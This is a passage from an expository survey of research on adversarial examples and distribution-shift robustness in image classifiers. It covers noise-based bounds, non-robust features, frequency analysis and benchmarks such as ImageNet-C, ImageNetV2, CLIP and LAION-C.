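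Earlier theorems of this kind dealt with artificial data. For example, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied points on high-dimensional spheres in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). Nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs, but noisy copies of one photograph follow a Gaussian by construction, so the 2019 theorem applies to them.

However, the inequality doesn't bound the distance to an error from the clean image, where attacks usually start. It only bounds distances from the noisy copies. Suppose a classifier is right about everything within 38.96 of a clean photograph and wrong about everything beyond. With $\sigma=0.1$ and 150,528 values, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside that ball. The typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean photograph is 38.96 from the nearest one. Only experiments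 can show that real networks don't behave like this.

The inequality also implies only that low error in noise is necessary for resisting attacks on noisy images, not that it is sufficient. Among error sets with a given error rate, the typical noisy copy is farthest from an error when the set is a half-space, and other shapes can bring errors much closer. As Goodfellow had pointed out in 2018, attacks can also find errors that take up no volume, which random noise would never hit.

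### Measurements on real networks

Ford and colleagues tested whether the half-space formula works for clean images. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released.

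Most images were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicted. The attack may have missed closer errors, so the measured distances are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error.

The formula can be less accurate for a single image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts, found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A prediction based on one wrong class can therefore badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

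Ford and colleagues also attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and compared the median distance to the nearest error with the isoperimetric bound. For all five networks, the distances were close to the maximum the bound allows. A network near this limit can move errors farther from noisy images only by making fewer mistakes on such images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced these mistakes, and Ford and colleagues attribute most of its gain in robustness to that reduction.

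Training on noisy images also helps against attacks, though less than adversarial training does. Ford and colleagues call the improvement moderate. One reason it isn't larger may be that networks don't fully learn to handle the noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained at $\sigma=0.15$ got 99.9% of its noisy training images right but only 77.5% of noisy test images, while an ordinary network got about 95% of clean test images right.

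The network can also learn something surprisingly specific. An ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise classified 57% of images correctly at a standard benchmark's most severe level of Gaussian noise. On the benchmark's published files, which store the images as compressed JPEGs, it classified only 10% correctly, although people can hardly see the difference.

### Noise as a test for defences

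Accuracy under noise is far easier to measure than robustness to attacks, since it only requires adding random noise and counting the mistakes. Ford and colleagues therefore recommended that papers on defences also report accuracy under noise and other common corruptions, such as blur and fog.

They measured accuracy in Gaussian noise for several ImageNet defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already broken, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. None of them improved it. The inventors of these defences could have used this test to get a warning without designing a new attack.

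The test can also raise a false alarm, as Ford and colleagues' appendix shows. The MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues resists $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3, but it handles noise worse than an undefended network. In Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, it scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the undefended network. When noise turned a random fifth of the pixels black or white, the scores were 27.5% and 81.4%. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so a network can cancel small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white. This rounding makes the network far from linear, so the half-space argument no longer applies.

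Failure on noisy images is thus a reason to examine a defence more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the defence works. Passing the test is even less conclusive, because a network trained on noise will pass easily. Ford and colleagues make a stronger argument when they add that a system that errs on naturally degraded images is already insecure, which extends the 2018 point about attackers who wait for an ordinary mistake.

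### Fragile patterns that carry real information

The argument so far explains errors under attack by errors in noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that it doesn't explain why networks fail in noise. They proposed that networks rely on patterns in the data that predict the right label but can be reversed by a tiny change.

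For two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0,$$

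where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this condition. Say that a faint texture averages +0.5 on dogs and −0.5 on cats, so that its correlation with the label is 0.5. If an attacker can always shift it by 0.8 towards the wrong class, the correlation becomes −0.3, and the texture now counts as evidence for the wrong answer. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such a texture, since it rewards accuracy and nothing else.

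To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a target class at random, added a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network choose that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that people still see as a dog might now be labelled "ship". A new network trained on these images got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. In the same experiment on a nine-class version of ImageNet, the score was 87.9%.

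The perturbations may have added faint traces of something a person would recognise as a ship, and Gabriel Goh of OpenAI found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment deals with this by choosing the target with a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog gets the label "frog". A network that relied on the visible content would learn to call real dogs frogs. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that holds for real images.

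Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. They used an adversarially trained network to generate images containing only the features it relied on, then trained a new network on those images in the ordinary way. Under attacks with an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.25, the new network had 48.2% accuracy, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images. At a bound of 0.5, its accuracy fell to 21.9%, while a network adversarially trained on the original images had 70.9%. The training data therefore affects robustness, but filtering it this way recovers only part of what adversarial training achieves.

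This account and the noise argument are compatible. Random noise should disturb fragile features more than sturdy ones, so training on noise should make a network rely less on the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues expected this effect, which would explain why noise training gives some protection against attacks.

### The exchange in Distill

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published a set of comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces them. In one comment, Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, who had built the corruption benchmark that Ford and colleagues used, argued that the paper's finding was a special case of something already familiar. Researchers who study distribution shift had long thought that models learn superficial correlations, perform well while these hold, and fail when the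 data changes. An attack is such a change, chosen to do as much damage as possible.

Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that researchers should define robustness more broadly and use harder, more varied tests. They considered $\ell_p$ robustness very limited and largely unrelated to security or real-world reliability. They also warned that adversarial training could make a model perform worse in ordinary conditions, because it replaces one set of superficial correlations with another.

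In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely agreed, accepting that $\ell_p$-bounded changes are a very small subset of those that models should withstand. But they defended the novelty of their account. They said most researchers had treated weakness to noise as a flaw that would disappear as models improved, whereas their experiments suggested that a model could get better at its task by relying on features sensitive to noise. They also said their main concern was the mismatch between what models use and what people can perceive, and that small perturbations were a convenient tool for studying it.

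That reply answers the charge of triviality better than the charge of narrowness. The relabelling experiment shows that the perturbations themselves hold enough information to train a working classifier, which a general appeal to "superficial correlations" does not show. But it gives defence researchers no reason to keep testing against small perturbations alone, and the authors didn't claim that it did.

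*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a comment by Nakkiran (2019), also narrowed the claim. He constructed adversarial examples that exploited quirks of one classifier and had no basis in the data. They didn't transfer to other networks, and a new network could not learn the task from them. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist. Their argument requires only that some attacks use real features, since training that doesn't discourage those features will leave a model vulnerable.

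### A test with waves

The comment by Gilmer and Hendrycks drew on *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). Yin and colleagues asked why training on noise or attacks helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. They answered using the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, like the gradual darkening of a sky. High-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next and make up fine detail and grain.

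Networks can use both the high and the low frequencies in an image. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images that kept only their highest frequencies. These images looked blank to people, but accuracy was above 50%. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images were blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30%.

They mapped a trained network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding one wave at a time to test images, always at the same $\ell_2$ size, and recording the error rate. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noise both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the very lowest.

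This fits the pattern of gains and losses across corruptions. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so networks that rely less on fine detail perform better on both. Fog and low contrast mostly change the gradual variations across the image, which these networks rely on more.

Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by placing a filter that removed high frequencies in front of a network. With the filter, accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 72.7% to 89.3%, and accuracy on fog fell from 90.0% to 81.9%. The training used no noise or attacks, so the shift towards low frequencies can produce the trade-off by itself.

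But frequency alone doesn't explain what helps with fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, which should have helped if frequency were all that mattered. Instead, accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, and it fell at every lighter level too, even though the network had become less sensitive to low-frequency waves. They suggest that natural images carry most of their content in low frequencies, so a network can't just learn to ignore them. That is plausible, but it also means that matching a corruption's frequencies isn't enough without matching its structure. Fog lightens and flattens a whole scene in a coordinated way, while noise with the same frequencies is random.

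The frequency analysis also explains why defences such as JPEG compression kept failing. Several researchers had tried compression on the theory that attacks are concentrated in high frequencies, which it removes. Attacks against an ordinary network contain relatively more high-frequency change than natural images, but the network is also weak at most other frequencies, so an attacker can use those instead. On ImageNet, adding a single large wave pattern to every picture cut accuracy below 10%, though people could still see what the pictures showed. This is a content-preserving attack in the sense of the 2018 critique, and it requires neither gradients nor repeated attempts.

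Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that a network's sensitivity to particular frequencies depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. They also developed a training penalty that changes this sensitivity, and got better accuracy on robustness tests. The map for one CIFAR-10 network is therefore a poor guide to networks in general.

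### Gains and losses by corruption

Gilmer and Hendrycks supported their warning about adversarial training by citing a fall in accuracy on fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. In the detailed results of Ford and colleagues, those figures are for reduced contrast, not fog, at the highest of five severities on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with common corruptions. Accuracy on fog at the same severity fell from 76.6% to 44.2%, a slightly larger drop, so the mistake doesn't weaken the warning.

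These are the worst cases. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over the five severities, for some of the corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes them.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
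|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | 82.6 | 89.4 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
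| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of the fifteen corruptions and lowered it on seven. It helped most with noise, glass blur and pixelation. Some of the losses only reflect the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images, which is nine points lower than the ordinary network's. For example, it does about as well on brightened images as on clean ones. Fog, however, lowers its accuracy by about 15 points relative to clean images, compared with about 6 for the ordinary network.

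The damage on contrast is harder to estimate. The adversarially trained network scored 77.0% in both papers, but the ordinary network scored 92.2% for Ford and colleagues and 82.3% for Yin and colleagues. The average loss is about 15 points or about 5, depending on which ordinary network is the baseline.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how one averages the results. It raised mean accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but came out 8% worse than ordinary training on the benchmark's relative score, which divides a model's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging. The ordinary network makes few mistakes on brightened images, so when error rises from 5% to 13%, it more than doubles in relative terms, and this outweighs larger absolute gains elsewhere.

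The evidence on adversarial training is also limited. The two papers' scores for the adversarially trained network agree to within about a tenth of a point on every corruption, so they almost certainly tested the same network. Ford and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on ImageNet because nobody had released a suitably robust ImageNet network.

ImageNet results for training on noise show the same trade-off. Yin and colleagues found that noise training raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but cut accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. The loss in fog depends on the file format, however. When Ford and colleagues used the compressed benchmark files, noise training slightly improved accuracy in light fog and lowered it by less than 3 points in the heaviest fog.

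The link between attacks and Gaussian noise is fairly strong for ordinary photographs. The half-space formula roughly predicts how far away errors are, and adversarial training reduces errors in noise. But the link doesn't extend to corruptions in general. Making a model robust to $\ell_p$ attacks with the methods of 2019 would have helped it cope with grain but made it worse with fog. AutoAugment, whose designers tuned it for accuracy on clean images rather than resistance to attacks, beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation. For corruptions, at least, training on varied image changes worked better than searching for the worst case among small ones.

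### Later explanations

Later work has mostly concerned what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small details people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than being meaningless artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are. If they were as useful as natural features, a network trained on them alone should learn representations that work well beyond the single classification task that Ilyas and colleagues used.

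In 2026, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* returned to Nakkiran's distinction between attacks that exploit features of the data and "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of trained weights. The distinction matters for the noise argument because a noise test could miss a blind spot that takes up almost no volume.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look inside the network instead. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. It stores each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and since there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others. If a target feature overlaps with feature $i$ by $\epsilon_i$, and an attacker activates feature $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$,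 the target changes by

$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Few features are active on ordinary images, and the network can learn to suppress the small interference between them. An attacker can choose the $\delta_i$ so that all the terms have the same sign, as in the attack on the linear dog classifier.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from one dip in the trend. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and networks trained without it had about twice as much interference between features.

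In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could change only the robustness. They measured superposition indirectly, through the error of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders had lower error on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is suggestive, but the activations of a network that had learned fewer features would also be easier to rebuild, and adversarial training does reduce accuracy on clean images.

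If superposition is a main cause of adversarial examples, it would help explain why attacks and noise are related but not interchangeable. The mathematical results behind superposition show that a network can recover its features with high probability when interference is random, but this guarantee does not cover interference that an opponent coordinates. Gorton and Lewis list six facts that a theory of adversarial examples should account for, including the transfer of attacks between networks and the relabelling result of Ilyas and colleagues, but they do not include the harm that adversarial training does in fog.

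## Tests on corrupted images and naturally changed data

The fog and blur scores above come from CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of a benchmark called ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced both in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They observed that researchers by then often used "robustness" to mean adversarial robustness. Speech recognition researchers, by contrast, worked mainly on street noise, wind and background chatter, because those problems were common and unsolved. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard test of the same kind for images.

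They define corruption robustness as a classifier's accuracy on corrupted inputs, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

Corruption robustness is an average-case measure because nobody chooses the corruption $c$ to suit the model or the image. In principle, each corruption is weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Nobody knows those frequencies, so ImageNet-C weights each type of corruption equally, and a score on it doesn't estimate a model's error rate in any particular setting.

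### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The benchmark has fifteen types of corruption in four groups:

- *Noise:* Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from light arriving in discrete units; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- *Blur:* defocus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera that moves quickly towards the object.
- *Weather:* snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness.
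- *Digital:* contrast, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Software applies each of the 15 corruption types at five severities to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which gives 75 corruptions and 3.75 million test images. The mildest corruptions are barely noticeable, and the strongest can ruin the picture. Where possible, the software also varies the corruption between images, for instance by generating a new fog cloud for each one.

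Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these fifteen types, and to say so clearly if they do. They allow other training data and other distortions. Earlier experiments had shown that a network trained on one kind of blur didn't learn to cope with other kinds, so a good score after training on the test corruptions would make the network look more robust than it is. The test is meant to measure how a model handles something new, as people easily do when a new photo filter comes out. The benchmark includes four spare corruptions for tuning, one for each group.

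Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, has a corruption error of 57 for brightness and 89 for glass blur, so it makes 57% as many mistakes as AlexNet on the first and 89% as many on the second.

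A model can get a low mCE just by being accurate in general. To measure how much a model deteriorates, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract its error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

These are their 2019 results for networks without any special training:

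| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

On corrupted images, ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet, but its accuracy falls slightly more relative to clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness, measured by this fall, had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Designs newer than ResNet did better on both measures. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy doesn't fully explain performance on corrupted images.

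One of Hendrycks and Dietterich's results complicates the view that adversarial and non-adversarial robustness compete. They tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence against $\ell_\infty$ attacks that other researchers had already broken, on a companion benchmark that changes an image slightly from frame to frame and counts how often the predicted label flips. The defence reduced flips by 41%, making the network more stable under small non-adversarial changes.

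### New photographs from the same source

ImageNet-C consists of existing test photographs that software has corrupted. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead collected new, unaltered photographs, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, contains 10,000 images.

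Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test set. In that case the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have gained the least on the new images. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the accuracies lay close to a line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2\%.$$

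For each point of accuracy that models gained on the old images, they gained slightly more than a point on the new ones. Chance doesn't explain the lower accuracy on the new images well, since with 10,000 images the sampling error is about one point in each direction. Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracies. But a later experiment found that human accuracy was similar on both test sets, so people don't seem to find the new images harder.

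The size of the drop is a misleading measure of robustness, because the line predicts smaller drops for models with higher accuracy on the old images. A model with 60% accuracy on those images is predicted to lose 13.6 points and one with 80% to lose 11.4, even if neither is unusually robust.

### Effective and relative robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), by Taori, Dave and colleagues including Recht and Nicholas Carlini, turned that observation into a measure. The team tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, a hundred times more than earlier studies. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 intended to be robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

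Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of $f$ is what it achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ordinary models only. They first converted each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is much larger than the step from 50% to 51%. For ImageNetV2, the fit was almost perfect ($r^2=1.00$ to two decimal places).

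Effective robustness can be high in a useless model, so they added a second measure. If $f$ is a model and $f'$ is the same model after someone has tried to make it robust, the relative robustness is

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f).$$

As an invented example, suppose that ordinary models with standard accuracy $x$ have shifted accuracy $\beta(x)=1.2x-30$, both in percent. A model scores 75% on the standard images and 60% on the shifted ones, which is on the line. A new training method changes its scores to 65% and 56%. An ordinary model with 65% standard accuracy would score only $1.2\times65-30=48\%$ on the shifted images, so the effective robustness is $+8$ points. But the shifted accuracy has fallen from 60% to 56%, so the relative robustness is $-4$ points, and the old model is still the better choice for the shifted images.

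Suppose that a larger network scores 80% and 66%. Its relative robustness is $+6$ points, but its effective robustness is zero because it still falls on the line. Taori and colleagues want a method to score above zero on both measures, and few of the 204 models did.

### What the 204 models showed

The study covers seven natural shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified images. Besides ImageNetV2, they include ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and several sets of video frames.

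The table compares versions of ResNet-50 from the study. The corruption column is an average over many corruptions, including those in ImageNet-C. The attack column is an average over several PGD attacks with small bounds; the largest $\ell_\infty$ bound is 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. DeepAugment and AugMix are methods for generating varied training images. The last column is in percentage points.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Attacked images (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
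|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 | 42 | 21 | −0.36 |
| On four of the corruptions | 73 | 52 | 23 | +0.05 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 76 | 58 | 34 | −0.08 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8 | 48 | 24 | 47 | +1.35 |
| On far more images, mostly from Instagram | 81 | 54 | 21 | +1.35 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on corrupted images by 16 points, but on ImageNetV2 the same network did about as well as an ordinary network of the same clean accuracy. Training directly on corruptions gave similar results. Compared with ordinary networks of the same clean accuracy, the network trained on fog scored 0.83 points lower on ImageNetV2, and the one trained on Gaussian noise scored 0.21 points higher.

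Adversarial training looks better in the last column, where the network gains 1.35 points of effective robustness, but its ImageNet accuracy is 28 points lower than the ordinary network's. It must therefore be far less accurate on the new photographs too. The network trained on extra data has the same effective robustness and is the most accurate of the five.

More data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts at once, but it didn't help reliably. One network trained on 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection had an effective robustness of −0.23. Any gains were small; at best, extra data reduced the expected drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Quantity alone didn't explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

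Adversarial training did have an effect on video. Taori and colleagues took a frame from each clip and scored the model on whichever of about twenty neighbouring frames it handled worst, which gave a worst case without an attacker. Adversarially trained models held up better than ordinary models of equal accuracy, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense, since neighbouring frames differ by small changes and these models were trained to resist small changes. But the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5 and −0.7, meaning that the ordinary ResNet-50 was still more accurate on these frames.

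Results on ImageNet-A, another of the seven sets, differed from those on the rest. Its makers downloaded labelled photographs and kept only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%) on it. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. An image set built around one model's mistakes is therefore very hard for that model and weaker ones, but newer models improve on it quickly. The same happened with Swag, a test of common sense in language. Its makers filtered the questions against existing models, and within two months a new model raised accuracy from well below human level to slightly above it.

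### A result that suits neither camp

Critics such as Gilmer and Hendrycks wanted more varied tests, and corruptions were the best-developed alternative to $\ell_p$ attacks. Taori and colleagues checked whether robustness to corruptions or to $\ell_p$ attacks predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among non-standard models, the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for $\ell_p$ attacks.

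The critics were right that robustness to small attacks is a poor predictor of how well a model handles new photographs. Robustness to fifteen kinds of corruption, such as snow, blur and noise, was also a poor predictor, despite their variety. Both kinds of test alter the pixels of an existing photograph, while a new photograph shows a different object in a different place and is taken by someone else.

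The two correlations are limited evidence because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges only from about −1.4 to +2.1 points across the whole study. That leaves little variation to predict, and part of it is probably noise from the choice of test images. The correlations might look quite different if some model had been ten points off the line.

The correlations also depend on the type of shift. On the first video set, steadiness had a correlation of 0.84 with robustness to attacks and about −0.6 with robustness to fog, which fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes models worse in fog. Robustness to some single corruptions correlated more strongly with robustness to natural shifts than the average over all corruptions did. Robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a network trained on brightness changes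 gained almost no effective robustness there, so brightness robustness seems to accompany effective robustness without causing it.

The strongest counterexample is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Hendrycks and others introduced it with DeepAugment, partly in response to an early version of the study. On ImageNet-R, a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. In *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023), Gojić, Vincan and colleagues say the two lines of work contradict each other on whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to real ones.

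The contradiction mostly disappears when the type of shift is specified. Adversarial training and heavy augmentation both discourage networks from relying on fine texture, which can help with paintings because they lack the fine texture of photographs. ImageNetV2 images have the usual texture, so the same training doesn't help there. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. "Natural distribution shift" covers changes that have little in common, so a method that handles one may not handle another.

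Taori and colleagues worried that people would use their paper to argue for dropping research on attacks or corruptions. They pointed out that adversarial examples are a security problem regardless of results on ImageNetV2.

### CLIP leaves the line

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, so it can classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet. CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models on several natural shifts, and its accuracy on the shifted data was well above the trend for ImageNet-trained models. Taori and colleagues had looked for effective robustness this large and not found it.

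*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness under distribution shift to its training data rather than to other possible causes, such as learning from captions. It also repeats the earlier observation that training on a random subset of the same data lowers a model's accuracy without changing its effective robustness. Effective robustness therefore depends on the source of the images rather than their number.

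Sketches and paintings are a shift for a model that has seen only ImageNet photographs, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from. If that training data included the conditions CLIP was tested on, it may not be generalising to new conditions at all.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They measured how similar two images were by how close together CLIP places them. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on drawings that were similar to its training data. It correctly classified up to 69% of those with duplicates there and 35%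 of those with no close match.

So far this supports the suspicion. In their main experiment, the researchers removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than that test image's closest match in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's nearest training example was then no closer to the test image than an ImageNet model's would be. They trained CLIP again on the remaining images. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, which surprised them.

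This rules out the simplest explanation, that CLIP has more or less memorised the tests, but it doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen. The procedure removes only images that are too close to a test image. Many drawings of other objects or by other artists may remain, and a model could learn from those what drawings are like. The similarity measure also comes from a CLIP model, so it will miss any resemblance that CLIP doesn't detect.

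Another problem with placing CLIP on the same graph as ImageNet models is that the standard test favors the ImageNet models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near duplicates of 2.67% of ImageNet's validation images in ImageNet's own training set, but of only 0.14% in LAION-400M. More generally, the validation images are closer to ImageNet's training images than to LAION's. If CLIP's score on the standard test (the horizontal axis) falls while its score on the shifted images stays the same, CLIP moves up relative to the line. Part of its effective robustness therefore comes from the choice of baseline, though we can't tell from the duplicate counts how large that part is.

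### LAION-C

ImageNet-C has the same weakness, since the web is also full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M for the corruptions by name and easily found examples. Researchers who train a model on the web therefore cannot keep Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the benchmark's corruptions. A good score on ImageNet-C may now mean that a model is robust, or only that its training data included similar corruptions.

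Li and colleagues responded with six distortions that they considered too odd to be common online:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar average colour.
- *Stickers* scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over the image.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- *Glitched* shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colours.
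- *Vertical lines* redraws it in short line segments.
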